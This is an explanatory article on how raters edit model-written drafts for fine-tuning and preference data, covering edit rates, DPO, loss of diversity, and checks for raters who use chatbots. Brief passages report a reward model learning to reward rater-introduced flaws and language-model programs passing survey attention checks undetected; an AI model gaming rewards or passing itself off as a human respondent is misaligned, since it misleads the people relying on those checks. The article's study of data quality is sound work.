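If a rater rewrites 14 words of a 280-word answer, 95% of the training targets come from the draft. When the model in training also wrote the draft, most of those words were already likely, so training on them changes the model little. When another model wrote the draft, the model in training mostly learns to imitate that model. Either way, an error that the rater overlooks counts as much as one of her corrections.

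Developers can also collect demonstrations without having people edit them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on building its Llama 3 models, describes fine-tuning data with only "small amounts" of human-curated material. For many prompts from its raters, Meta generated 10 to 30 answers and used a reward model to pick the best. People influenced that choice indirectly, through the preferences used to train the reward model.

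### Improving the preferred answer

Meta's raters compared two answers from different models, chose one, and rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better." Meta then encouraged them to edit the chosen answer to improve it. When they did, the item gave a ranking of three answers, with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second, and the rejected answer last.

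If two answers are both poor, choosing between them only shows which is less bad, while editing one can show what a good answer would look like.

Instead of editing an answer themselves, raters sometimes told the model what was wrong and had it rewrite the answer, so the model wrote the new wording. Meta says only that edited items make up "a portion" of its preference data, and its statistics don't separate raters' own edits from the model's rewrites.

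The procedure ranks the edited answer first by default, so it fails when an edit isn't an improvement. If a rater adds a mistake, or adds padding to look diligent, the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with that flaw.

### One item from draft to preference pair

Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. Two models answer:

- **Answer A:** "For an occasional headache, ibuprofen is a good choice. Take it with food, and drink plenty of water."
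- **Answer B:** "Take an aspirin, and skip tonight's warfarin."

A pharmacist prefers A because B tells the user to skip a prescribed drug. But ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for people on warfarin, so she replaces "ibuprofen" in A with "acetaminophen," which is usually safer. She has changed one of 18 words, an edit rate (HTER) of 5.6%.

The item now gives three preference pairs. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.2, the edited answer at 1.0 and B at −0.5. The formula that links scores to choices gives the probabilities below. The last column is one minus the probability, which measures how strongly training pushes the two scores apart.

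| Pair | Predicted probability of the recorded preference | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Edited over A | 45% | 0.55 |
| Edited over B | 82% | 0.18 |
| A over B | 85% | 0.15 |

The reward model already ranks both other answers above B, so most of the correction comes from the pair that differs by one word. Without the edit, the item would only have taught the model to favor an answer that recommends ibuprofen.

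The edit would also carry a lot of weight in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on pairs without a separate reward model. DPO increases this margin:

margin = β × [log(π(edited) / π₀(edited)) − log(π(A) / π₀(A))]

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy gives to it, and β is a constant. The words before the first change ("For an occasional headache") have the same probability in both answers, so their probabilities cancel. Those of the words after it don't cancel exactly, because these words follow a different drug name. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the pharmacist's word would be one of 18 targets.

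A rater with no medical training might also prefer A but replace "plenty" with "lots." His edit rate would also be 5.6%. The two answers in his pair would both be dangerous and differ only by a synonym, yet the reward model would be trained to score the edited one higher. If he makes that change often, the model may learn to give higher scores to answers that use "lots."

Meta discarded pairs with similar answers, which makes sense when two models wrote the answers independently. But an edited answer is usually similar to its original, so a filter on textual similarity would remove both the pharmacist's correction and the synonym.

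### Separating feedback from editing

*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes human editing in unusual detail. The NVIDIA team had three to five raters write feedback of 50 to 250 words on each model answer. They sent the three pieces of feedback that agreed best on how helpful the answer was to a separate group of raters, who edited the answer. They left out answers that most raters had called perfect, and ones so unhelpful that they would need rewriting from scratch. More than 7,000 people took part, and the rules barred them from using language models. The resulting training set contains edits of 14,461 answers.

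At first, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. When the researchers inspected the disagreements, they found that the feedback writers were right much more often. Their explanation is that editors had a reason to avoid noticing problems that would take a lot of work to fix, while feedback writers didn't. The edits that ignored the feedback shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while those that followed it lengthened them by 33, which fits this explanation because deleting text is easier than writing it. Similarly, people in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer suggestions if they had to type a correction.

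A published example shows what counted as a good edit. For the prompt "Tourism marriage," a model wrote a long answer about destination weddings, and one feedback writer called a bullet point on "unique experiences" unnecessary. The good edit removes that bullet and changes nothing else. The bad edit also removes a bullet about local economies and adds that many couples marry legally at home and hold a symbolic ceremony abroad.

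That advice might well help a user. Wang and colleagues call the edit bad because it goes beyond the feedback. That standard is sensible for training a model to follow feedback, but it doesn't measure which answer is better. The editor needed no knowledge of weddings to make the good edit; the judgment behind it came from the person who wrote the feedback.

NVIDIA first fine-tuned an editing model on the human edits, but it returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described clear problems. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to copy because the human editors had kept most of the original words. They then trained a reward model on pairs that ranked a good edit above either a bad edit or an unchanged copy. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editing model stopped returning answers unchanged.

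Feedback seems to help with hard prompts. On Arena Hard, where a GPT-4 model judges answers to 500 difficult prompts, an editing model trained with feedback scored 86.4 and one trained without it scored 84.5. The unedited answers scored 85.0. These scores have margins of error of about 1.5 points. On the easier AlpacaEval prompts, the model trained without feedback did better (67.4 against 64.4).

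### Correcting the first wrong step

For reasoning data, the person can correct a solution while the model is still working on it. circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes how a friend, R, did this for Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, while he was studying mathematics and philosophy:

1. R wrote a math question with a single final answer.
2. The model received the answer and tried to construct a line of reasoning that led to it.
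3. R marked the first line that failed and wrote a correct one.
4. The model continued from his correction, and they repeated the process until the whole solution was right.

A solution typically took up to three or four corrections. This is a secondhand account of one person's work, although circe's own job involves training language models on this kind of data. The procedure can produce several training signals. If R marks line 9 of a solution as the first failure, lines 1 to 8 become examples of sound steps and line 9 becomes an example of a bad one. His replacement and the original line 9 form a preference pair with the same preceding text. The completed solution can also serve as a demonstration, though if he wrote 3 of its 30 lines, the model wrote the other 27 and he only approved them.

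That approval can be wrong. If the first error was really on line 6, three faulty lines enter the data as sound, and the model continues from a false premise. A correct final answer is little evidence that the steps are sound, because the model had the answer from the start and could have generated faulty steps that lead to it. R might also "correct" an unusual but valid step because he would have solved the problem differently.

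His pay gave him some reason to find fault. The platform advertised $50 an hour but paid nothing for questions that the model solved quickly. Half of the assigned tasks were reviews of other people's prompts, which paid $25 an hour. Reviewers had to approve each question and its answer. This check can catch a badly posed problem but not a badly corrected step.

Meta used a similar procedure to teach Llama 3 to use tools such as a search engine. Raters compared two possible messages at each point in a conversation and edited one if both had major problems. The chosen or edited message then became part of the conversation, and the model continued from there. Meta had first fine-tuned the model on synthetic examples so that raters would have fewer edits to make.

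Models can also edit drafts that people write. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), models revised human-written solutions. Their instructions were to keep the original text and only insert reasoning behaviors, but the solutions became shorter on average, apparently because the models cut repetition. Training on the revised solutions worked slightly better than training on the originals, but the resulting model only matched a baseline that doesn't reason at length. A vendor could accurately say that people wrote these solutions while omitting that models revised them.

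### Editing drafted prompts and rubrics

Models can also draft prompts. People who edit these prompts check that they are realistic, clear and answerable. The prompts determine which tasks the model trains on, though the model usually isn't trained to write them. A set of polished but easy prompts can therefore waste training even if every label is correct.

Mistakes in a rubric do more damage because the rubric determines the reward. In the example rubric for a school social history, not inventing a diagnosis was worth half the points. If a model's draft leaves out that criterion, an answer that invents a diagnosis but meets the other two criteria scores 5 out of 5 instead of 5 out of 10. A missing criterion is as easy to overlook as a missing mask, but an expert who adds it changes the reward for every answer that invents a diagnosis, while polishing the other two criteria changes almost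 nothing.

Working conditions can discourage the more useful kind of edit. The communications specialist who spoke to bianet said that team leads rarely answered questions about changing guidelines, and that raters worried about losing their work over a single poorly rated task. A rater in that position may prefer to leave a drafted criterion unchanged.

Asking reviewers which version they prefer may not reveal the problem either. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) had 16 language-technology researchers compare model-written and human-written test items, including questions and edits of existing text. The reviewers often preferred the model-written items. Some of the human-written items didn't follow the guidelines strictly, although the study's authors still considered them valid. A reviewer can therefore prefer a model's draft because it follows the guidelines more closely,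 even when the human version would make a good test item.

### Supplied text against an empty box

Two experiments compared data from people who edited supplied text with data from people who started from nothing. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) studied a task in which raters read a sentence and write three more. If the original sentence is true, one of the three must be true, one must be false and one could be either. Some raters started with empty boxes, while others edited a copy of the original sentence or a similar sentence from Wikipedia. No model wrote the supplied text, so the experiment tests the effect of editing, not of a model's style.

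The researchers collected 8,500 examples with each method. They trained two language models, RoBERTa and XLNet, on the examples, then trained and tested them on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks.

| | Empty boxes | Copy of the sentence | Similar sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per three sentences | 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Labels a model could guess from the written sentence alone | 57.9% | 40.4% | 45.1% |
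| RoBERTa's SuperGLUE score | 72.2 | 69.6 | 70.3 |
| XLNet's SuperGLUE score | 67.7 | 67.0 | 67.2 |

Editing drafts saved no time, but it removed some word patterns that gave away the answer. Raters who started with empty text boxes used "never" 255 times, 231 of them in sentences that had to be false, so a model could learn to spot the word instead of comparing the sentences. This pattern largely disappeared when raters edited drafts.

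Even so, the edited data was less useful for training, though all three sets beat the scores without extra training (67.3 for RoBERTa and 62.7 for XLNet). Bowman and colleagues suggest that writing from scratch encouraged creativity, and that this benefit outweighed the harm from the giveaways. Many of the same raters used several methods in turn, and they had received more feedback by the time they started editing, which should have helped the edited data. A follow-up, *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples: The Best of Bad Options* (2020), compared writing with labeling sentences that software had paired, and concluded that writing was better but still flawed.

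In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia passages and earned a bonus for each valid question that a question-answering model got wrong. Some could press a button to get a question drafted by a second model, then edit or ignore it. The software suggested either the questions to which the drafting model assigned the highest probability or those on which the question-answering model did worst. In some conditions it also suggested which part of the passage should be the answer.

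The table compares unassisted workers with those who had suggestions from a model trained on earlier adversarial questions. The last two columns show how new models trained on 2,000 questions from each condition scored on a difficult adversarial test and on a range of other question-answering datasets.

| Suggestions | Seconds per question | Questions that fooled the model | Seconds per success | Adversarial test | Other datasets |
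|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 1.9% | 4,863 | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Questions, likeliest first | 54.2 | 3.1% | 2,458 | 36.9 | 56.8 |
| Questions, hardest first | 63.9 | 6.3% | 1,262 | 34.9 | 56.7 |
| Questions and answers, likeliest first | 38.5 | 5.6% | 988 | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Questions and answers, hardest first | 44.2 | 9.5% | 668 | 36.2 | 55.2 |

With the most effective suggestions, workers fooled the model five times as often and needed less than a seventh of the time per success. But some of that improvement came from the software, which had picked questions that the model was already getting wrong, so the worker may mainly have confirmed that the question was valid.

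A higher success rate also didn't guarantee better training data. The condition with the highest success rate scored four points lower on the adversarial test than the condition with a 5.6% success rate. On the other datasets, none of the 15 assisted conditions in which workers tried to fool the model matched the unassisted score of 58.8. Bartolo and colleagues call the results outside the hardest tests comparable, and with 2,000 questions per condition, the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Still, measuring only speed and success rate would not have revealed these differences in test scores.

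Drafts probably saved time here because some were usable as they stood, whereas Bowman and colleagues' raters had to rewrite nearly every sentence they were given. In a condition with no bonus for fooling the model, likely suggestions cut the time per question from 57 seconds to 38. When the software didn't suggest answers, crowdworkers requested an average of 0.73 suggested questions per example, so they must have written at least 27% of those examples without one. Labeling the whole dataset "model-assisted" would hide this.

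### What recent technical reports disclose

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 rarely describe human editing explicitly, and more often describe people rating a model's outputs. *Step-Audio-EditX Technical Report* (2025), on a speech model, describes raters who scored 20 outputs per prompt on a five-point scale. The developers kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than three points, which means a 5 and a 1 if scores were whole numbers. *AuK Technical Report* (2026), on another speech model, describes raters who marked 10 or 20 outputs as failures, partial successes or successes. NVIDIA's companion dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), also uses ratings, from three to five people per item.

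Rating model outputs has a practical advantage over editing them, because 20 scored outputs give 190 possible pairs to compare, all in the model's own words. But if all 20 wrongly recommend ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, ranking them won't produce an answer with the right drug.

Models can also do the editing. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) describes preference pairs made by having a model improve weak tutoring answers and worsen good ones, with human judgments used only for the test set. These pairs have the same form as human edits, so readers can't tell from a dataset's format whether a person made the improvement.

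Developers' rules on human raters' use of language models differ. NVIDIA barred its raters from using them, while the guideline for human raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) included passages on their use. Google's contract raters were rewriting Gemini's answers as recently as 2025, so the lack of any mention of editing in a report is weak evidence that the developer didn't buy any.

### Telling a small judgment from none

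A project needs checks beyond the edit rate, which can't distinguish a pharmacist's correction from a synonym swap, or a checked draft from an unread one.

A project can plant errors in some drafts and leave others sound. Suppose each rater receives 20 of each. A careful rater repairs 15 of the errors and changes 2 of the sound drafts, for 17 edits in total. A careless rater swaps words in 12 drafts of each kind, for 24 edits in total, and repairs 1 error by chance. A manager who looked only at edit counts would think the careless rater was more diligent.

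To check whether a rater's edits improve the answers, an expert can compare each original with its edited version, in random order and without knowing which is which. If the edits make no real difference, the expert should prefer the edited version about half the time. With 100 edits, chance could easily produce anything from 40% to 60%, so a rate of 75% would be good evidence that the rater is improving the answers. The expert should also be able to answer "no real difference," which helps identify edits that only swap synonyms.

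Drafts that raters approve without editing need a separate audit. Suppose 12% of the raw drafts contain a serious error. If experts find serious errors in only 3% of the drafts a rater approved unchanged, the rater is screening out many of the flawed drafts. If they find them in 12%, the rater's approval is no better than random selection.

Asking editors to give reasons for their changes also helps, as long as someone checks them. A reviewer can verify "Ibuprofen increases bleeding risk with warfarin" in a minute, but "improved flow" could describe almost any edit. NVIDIA required editors to summarize their changes, then used a model to check whether each summary addressed the feedback. This catches editors whose summaries show that they ignored the feedback, but not those who claim changes they didn't make, so the check should also compare the answer before and after editing.

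Finally, a project can test whether raters could write a good answer on their own. Meta required prospective raters for its earlier Llama 2 project to write answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts, and staff graded each answer by hand, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Repeating a test like this during a project, without drafts, would show whether raters still know enough to judge the drafts they approve.

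## Loss of diversity in edited drafts

Raters can pass all of these checks while the dataset loses variety, because each check covers one answer at a time. If 100 careful raters each improve a draft from the same model, the buyer may get 100 good answers that make the same two or three points.

### Better answers, fewer ideas

Suppose four raters answer the question "What should I do in my first week after losing my job?" from scratch, and four others edit a model's drafts. A reviewer scores each answer from 1 to 5.

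| Written from scratch | Rating | Edited from a draft | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how long your savings will last. | 3 | Take a deep breath, then update your résumé. | 4 |
| Tell your family before you do anything else. | 2 | Take a short break, then update your résumé. | 4 |
| Call three old colleagues and ask for leads. | 4 | Take a deep breath, then review your budget. | 5 |
| Sleep, walk and leave the applications until Monday. | 3 | Take a day off, then update your résumé. | 3 |

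Editing raises the average rating from 3 to 4, so a user who reads only one answer is better off with an edited one. But the unedited answers contain four different suggestions, while three of the four edited answers give the same main advice and all four edited answers open the same way.

### Four ways to measure variety

The simplest measure of diversity is the share of n-grams (sequences of n words) that are distinct. Each answer above contains seven two-word sequences, for 28 per set. All 28 are distinct in the first set, but only 16, or 57%, are in the second. This measure treats paraphrases as different, since "update your résumé" and "refresh that CV" have no words in common. It also falls as a collection grows and common phrases recur, so a fair comparison needs sets of about the same length.

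Compression ratio is the size of a file divided by its size after compression with a program such as gzip. If 60 kilobytes of answers shrink to 20, the ratio is 3, and a higher ratio means more repetition. The ratio doesn't detect paraphrases, and repeated headings can raise it even if the content varies. Because gzip finds repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, the order of the answers can change the result.

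To catch paraphrases, researchers use embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The usual score for two embeddings a and b is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Averaging the similarity of every pair of answers (six pairs for four answers) gives the mean pairwise similarity. It doesn't show whether the answers share a topic, a style or an idea. Rewording can also lower it without adding any ideas, as Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* about stories that keep the same plot.

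The most direct method is to have people or a model group the answers by main idea and then calculate the effective number of ideas:

effective number = e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers with idea i. A set with four equally common ideas scores 4. The edited set, with three answers about résumés and one about budgets, scores about 1.8. The score depends on how finely the grouping separates ideas, so the same grouping rules should apply to every set.

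### Why editing leaves so much in place

Because editors usually make local changes, a draft's opening and structure tend to survive along with its choice of content.

Suppose 75% of a model's drafts recommend updating a résumé, compared with 10% of answers from people who write alone. Each editor keeps the draft's recommendation 80% of the time and otherwise writes what she would have written without it. The share of edited answers about résumés is:

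0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.62

Even though editors replace a fifth of the recommendations, the résumé is still six times as common as it would be without the drafts.

Jo and Raghavan (2026) studied this process in two randomized experiments, reported in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the other, 400 people wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could use GPT-5 Mini as they liked, and most of them asked it for at least one full draft (91% for stories, 83% for pitches).

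On seven embedding measures, the model's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the final texts were. Many of the story drafts began with "I woke up in" or introduced the narrator by name. People restored a lot of variety through editing and further prompting, but in 19 of 28 comparisons the final texts were still significantly more alike than texts people wrote without a model. In the final stories, the difference in wording had almost disappeared, but the difference on the embedding measures remained. A project that counts only distinct n-grams could miss this remaining similarity.

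Stories by people who kept little of the model's text were about as varied as stories written without it. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants chose how much to keep, and those who kept less may have been more original writers anyway.

People who edit a model's draft may not notice what they leave unchanged. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studied 81 people who wrote wedding vows, apology letters and other personal texts. They edited a model's draft to sound like themselves for some tasks and wrote alone for others. In both cases they first listed the details they wanted to include, so the content of the drafts came partly from them.

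Edited texts by different people were about 0.7 standard deviations less alike in style than the raw drafts, but about 1.4 standard deviations more alike than unassisted texts. A person's edited text also resembled other people's edited texts more than it resembled that person's own unassisted writing. Yet participants thought their edited texts represented their style just as well as their unassisted texts did. The edited and unassisted texts were for different tasks, which may account for part of the difference in style between them. Still, asking raters whether an answer sounds like them is a poor test of whether editing has removed the draft's style.

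### Experiments on essays, stories and culture

Most of the evidence comes from people who had help with their own writing, not from paid raters who edit training data. Raters' writing may lose more variety, because they have less reason to express themselves and often work under time pressure. But strict guidelines may also make raters' unassisted answers more alike, leaving less variety to lose.

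Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, come closest to a commercial setting. They hired 38 freelance writers to produce 300 argumentative essays on ten topics. A third of the essays were written without a model. For the others, writers could request five possible continuations at a time, either from GPT-3, a base model trained only to predict text, or from InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. The writers accepted suggestions about 70% of the time with both models.

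The table gives each group's results. Similarity here is the word overlap between essays' key points, based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

| | No model | Base model | Feedback-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text from the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Average similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct five-word sequences | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
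| Distinct key points | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |

InstructGPT, the feedback-tuned model, reduced variety, while GPT-3, the base model, had no statistically significant effect on similarity. InstructGPT's five suggestions were also more alike than GPT-3's. The writers' own sentences were about as varied with a model as without one, so the loss came mainly from the text the model supplied.

The differences are small, and the significance test for similarity treats the essays' scores as independent, although each pair of essays contributes to two scores. The permutation test that Padmakumar and He used for key points avoids this problem. The more important limitation for labeling is that the model wrote only about a third of each essay. In a lightly edited draft, the model may have written 90% or more, so the loss of diversity could be much larger.

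In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers story ideas from a language model, then had 600 people evaluate 293 stories. Evaluators rated the stories by writers with access to these ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were also more alike. The researchers warn in the University of Exeter's *AI found to boost individual creativity* that higher ratings give each writer a reason to use the model more, which may reduce variety further. Raters who earn bonuses for highly rated answers have the same incentive to use a model.

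Variety also comes from differences among raters, and drafts can reduce those differences. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote to a boss to ask for leave. Some wrote alone, and others had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. With the suggestions, the Indians wrote more like the Americans in both content and style, and described their own food and festivals from a Western point of view. The suggestions also saved the Americans more effort than they saved the Indians.

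The groups were small, with only 24 Indians in the unassisted one. But a buyer who hires raters in India to get Indian perspectives should check whether those perspectives still appear in the edited drafts, because even a dataset with raters from 20 countries can describe subjects such as holidays mostly the way one country does.

### How narrow are the drafts?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar models' answers are before anyone edits them. They asked 25 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. In 79% of the combinations of model and question, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

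These figures may be weaker evidence that models have very few ideas than they seem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same question will get a high similarity score even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a format and a tone. In Jiang and colleagues' own data, pairs of answers with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

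Some of the effect remains after this correction. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas.

The more serious gap is that neither study has human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Many people might also choose this ancient comparison, so the figure alone doesn't show that models' answers are less varied than people's. The researchers tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

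A buyer who wants to know how much variety drafts remove needs a control group that works on the same prompts without seeing the drafts. A similarity of 0.8 could mean a large loss of variety on a prompt where the control group scores 0.5, but hardly any where it scores 0.78.

### When answers should be alike

Variety is undesirable in answers to many prompts. No answer to a user on warfarin should recommend ibuprofen, and every answer that feeds into another program should follow the required format. Li and colleagues suggest that variety may also matter less in coding, where people often care more about quality and consistency.

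Some parts of an answer should be the same across raters, while others can vary. Advice on losing a job should always give the right deadline for claiming benefits, but it can start with money, family or sleep. A project can list the parts that must agree and measure diversity only in the rest, so that a wrong deadline doesn't raise the diversity score.

Demonstration datasets often contain only one answer per prompt, so a buyer can't see whether other raters would have given the same answer. The buyer can still see repeated openings and structures across prompts, but measuring the range of ideas requires a pilot with several answers to each prompt.

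### Remedies a buyer can test

One remedy is to have the rater write an outline before a model writes the draft. Li and colleagues tested at which step a person adds the most variety. Each story went through a plan, a first draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People did one type of step, and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. They aimed for 24 stories per arrangement and measured diversity as one minus the average similarity.

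| What people did | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Planned | 0.36 |
| Wrote the first version | 0.28 |
| Reviewed | 0.21 |
| Revised | 0.40 |

Stories made entirely by people had an average diversity score of 0.53, compared with 0.19 for those made entirely by the model. Human planning closed much of that gap, and readers rated the human-planned stories about as creative as the model's own. Human review added almost no diversity, so projects where raters tell a model what to fix and let it do the rewriting may end up with similar texts.

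Revising, the role most like editing a draft, added the most variety. But participants who revised were told to make the story as creative as possible, and they often removed or transformed parts of the plot. A rater whose job is to correct mistakes has less reason to make such changes. The revised stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four arrangements, although the differences among the four weren't statistically significant.

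Outlining first doesn't guarantee variety. Jo and Raghavan gave their story writers up to five minutes to plan without a model, and the assisted stories were still more alike. Baumler and colleagues' participants supplied their own details, but their texts still had the model's style. A project should therefore have the model draft from the rater's outline, check that the draft keeps the rater's ideas, and measure style separately.

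Using several models takes raters no extra time, but Jiang and colleagues' results suggest it may not help much. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) raises the possibility that assistants with different roles would expose writers to a wider range of ideas, though they might also be distracting. A buyer can compare drafts from one model with drafts from several before involving any raters. If the mixed set doesn't contain a greater number of distinct ideas, the buyer has little reason to pay for the extra models.

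Changing the prompt takes even less effort. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, including one that described the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased variety on most embedding measures. But with the poet prompt, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

Another option is for software to search a collection of human answers to similar prompts, pick several that differ from one another, and show them to the rater or give them to the drafting model. None of the experiments above tested this. It could introduce ideas that the model rarely produces, but raters might all copy the same few examples, so different raters should see different ones. Human examples can also limit what people write, as the supplied sentences may have done in Bowman and colleagues' experiment.

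The most dependable source of unassisted ideas is a quota of answers written from scratch. In the résumé example, 62% of edited answers give the same advice. If raters write a random quarter of the answers without drafts, the share falls to 49%:

0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.49

The quota has a larger effect on rare ideas. Suppose 5% of people writing alone would suggest calling a union, but no draft does. The suggestion appears in only 1% of edited answers, where an editor has replaced the draft's advice with her own. With the quota, it appears in 2% of the whole dataset. The unassisted answers can also serve as the blind control arm, provided that raters don't secretly use a chatbot to write them.

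Finally, a buyer can pay for originality. Jo and Raghavan offered half their participants a bonus for being among the most original and the other half a bonus for meeting a quality standard. Among people who used the model, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. The effect on the stories wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because that experiment was smaller. Technical quality was slightly lower with the originality bonus. Such a bonus would suit open-ended advice but not medical facts, where the most unusual answer may be wrong.

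To compare these remedies, a project could give each arrangement the same 60 open-ended prompts and collect eight answers per prompt. Experts who don't know how raters produced the answers then rate their quality and group them by main idea. Suppose the pilot gives these results:

| | Minutes per answer | Quality (1–5) | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited drafts | 12 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
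| Drafts from three models | 12 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| Varied examples | 14 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| One quarter from scratch | 14 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Outline first | 15 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| All from scratch | 20 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

Here, outlining first would add 1.5 effective ideas per prompt and three minutes per answer, with no loss of quality. Before choosing it, the buyer should check that the gain doesn't depend on one or two unusually inventive raters. Jo and Raghavan dealt with a similar problem by recalculating their results with each participant left out in turn. If removing one rater cuts the outline arrangement from 3.6 ideas to 2.5, the gain may be due more to that rater than to outlining.

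## Finding low-effort raters and raters who use a chatbot

Blind labels and answers written from scratch are useful for comparison only if raters produce them without a model. Some raters have a chatbot do the work, and others click through it without reading. Vendors look for both groups with automated checks, many of which are older than chatbots.

### Checks on the answer

Software first checks each submission against format and other simple rules, rejecting empty fields, scores outside the scale and explanations that are too short. These checks catch slips and the laziest answers, but language models are very good at following format rules, and a minimum length may even favor them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid 250 people on two crowdsourcing platforms to complete a survey about drones and recorded how they typed. On one open question, the median answer was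 31 words among people suspected of using a language model and 12 words among the others. A 20-word minimum would have rejected at least half of the apparently human answers and accepted at least half of the suspect ones.

Next, a language model may critique the answer and prompt the rater to fix it before submitting. A critique can catch problems that fixed rules would miss, such as an explanation that contradicts the chosen score. But a cosmetic change may be enough to clear the warning, and the model may wrongly flag a correct answer. If the rater changes her answer because of the critique, her blind label becomes an assisted one. The project should therefore save her first version and let her dismiss the critique with a reason.

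Gold items catch raters who guess or haven't understood the guidelines, but a chatbot can often answer these items correctly. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, reports that a program built on a language model passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, the survey equivalent of gold items.

In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of suspected chatbot users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the other participants, although all three chatbots they tried got it right. Xu and Malkin think that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the rest themselves. Some good raters also fail checks on gold items by chance. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a 13% chance of scoring below 17 out of 20.

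A project can also show a rater the same item twice, some days apart. Someone who clicks at random on yes-or-no items will repeat their answer about half the time, while a careful rater might do so 90% of the time. If the project requires at least 7 matches on 10 repeated items, about 17% of random clickers will pass and about 1% of careful raters will fail. Careful raters are most likely to change their answers on close calls or when the guidelines have changed between showings.

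Repeated items don't catch people who are consistently wrong. One contractor quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* admitted to choosing between answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Someone who always picks the worst answer will pass a consistency test but fail gold items.

### Speed, keystrokes and pasting

Many people who collect data treat unusually fast work as a sign of cheating. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model, and 28 of the 44 named speed as a sign.

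Speed is weak evidence of low effort or chatbot use. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users took a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6 for the others, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. In Beck and colleagues' much larger experiment, time on task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. A speed check is good at catching someone who rates a 2,000-word document in four seconds, but a stricter limit will mostly flag experienced raters and fast readers.

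Records of typing and pasting work better. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every open question. They required a pattern because 31% of participants copied or pasted at least once. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question, so a rule against any pasting would flag many people who draft in a word processor or look up a term. Counting how often people left the survey page gave many false alarms and missed many suspected chatbot users, and mouse clicks hardly differed between suspected users and other participants.

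Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested 12 checks for AI agents, programs that can fill in a survey by themselves. They also gave the survey to 211 people in person to see how often each check flagged a human. Some checks each flagged more than 16% of these people, so those checks are too unreliable to justify accusing anyone. The best check, which looked for unnatural typing and pasting, flagged none of the 211 people and every survey that commercial agents completed under simple instructions.

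The false-alarm rate could be higher for raters at home, who may dictate their answers or paste from their own notes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their checks may miss people who write answers with some help from a model. This partial use is probably the more common problem for vendors.

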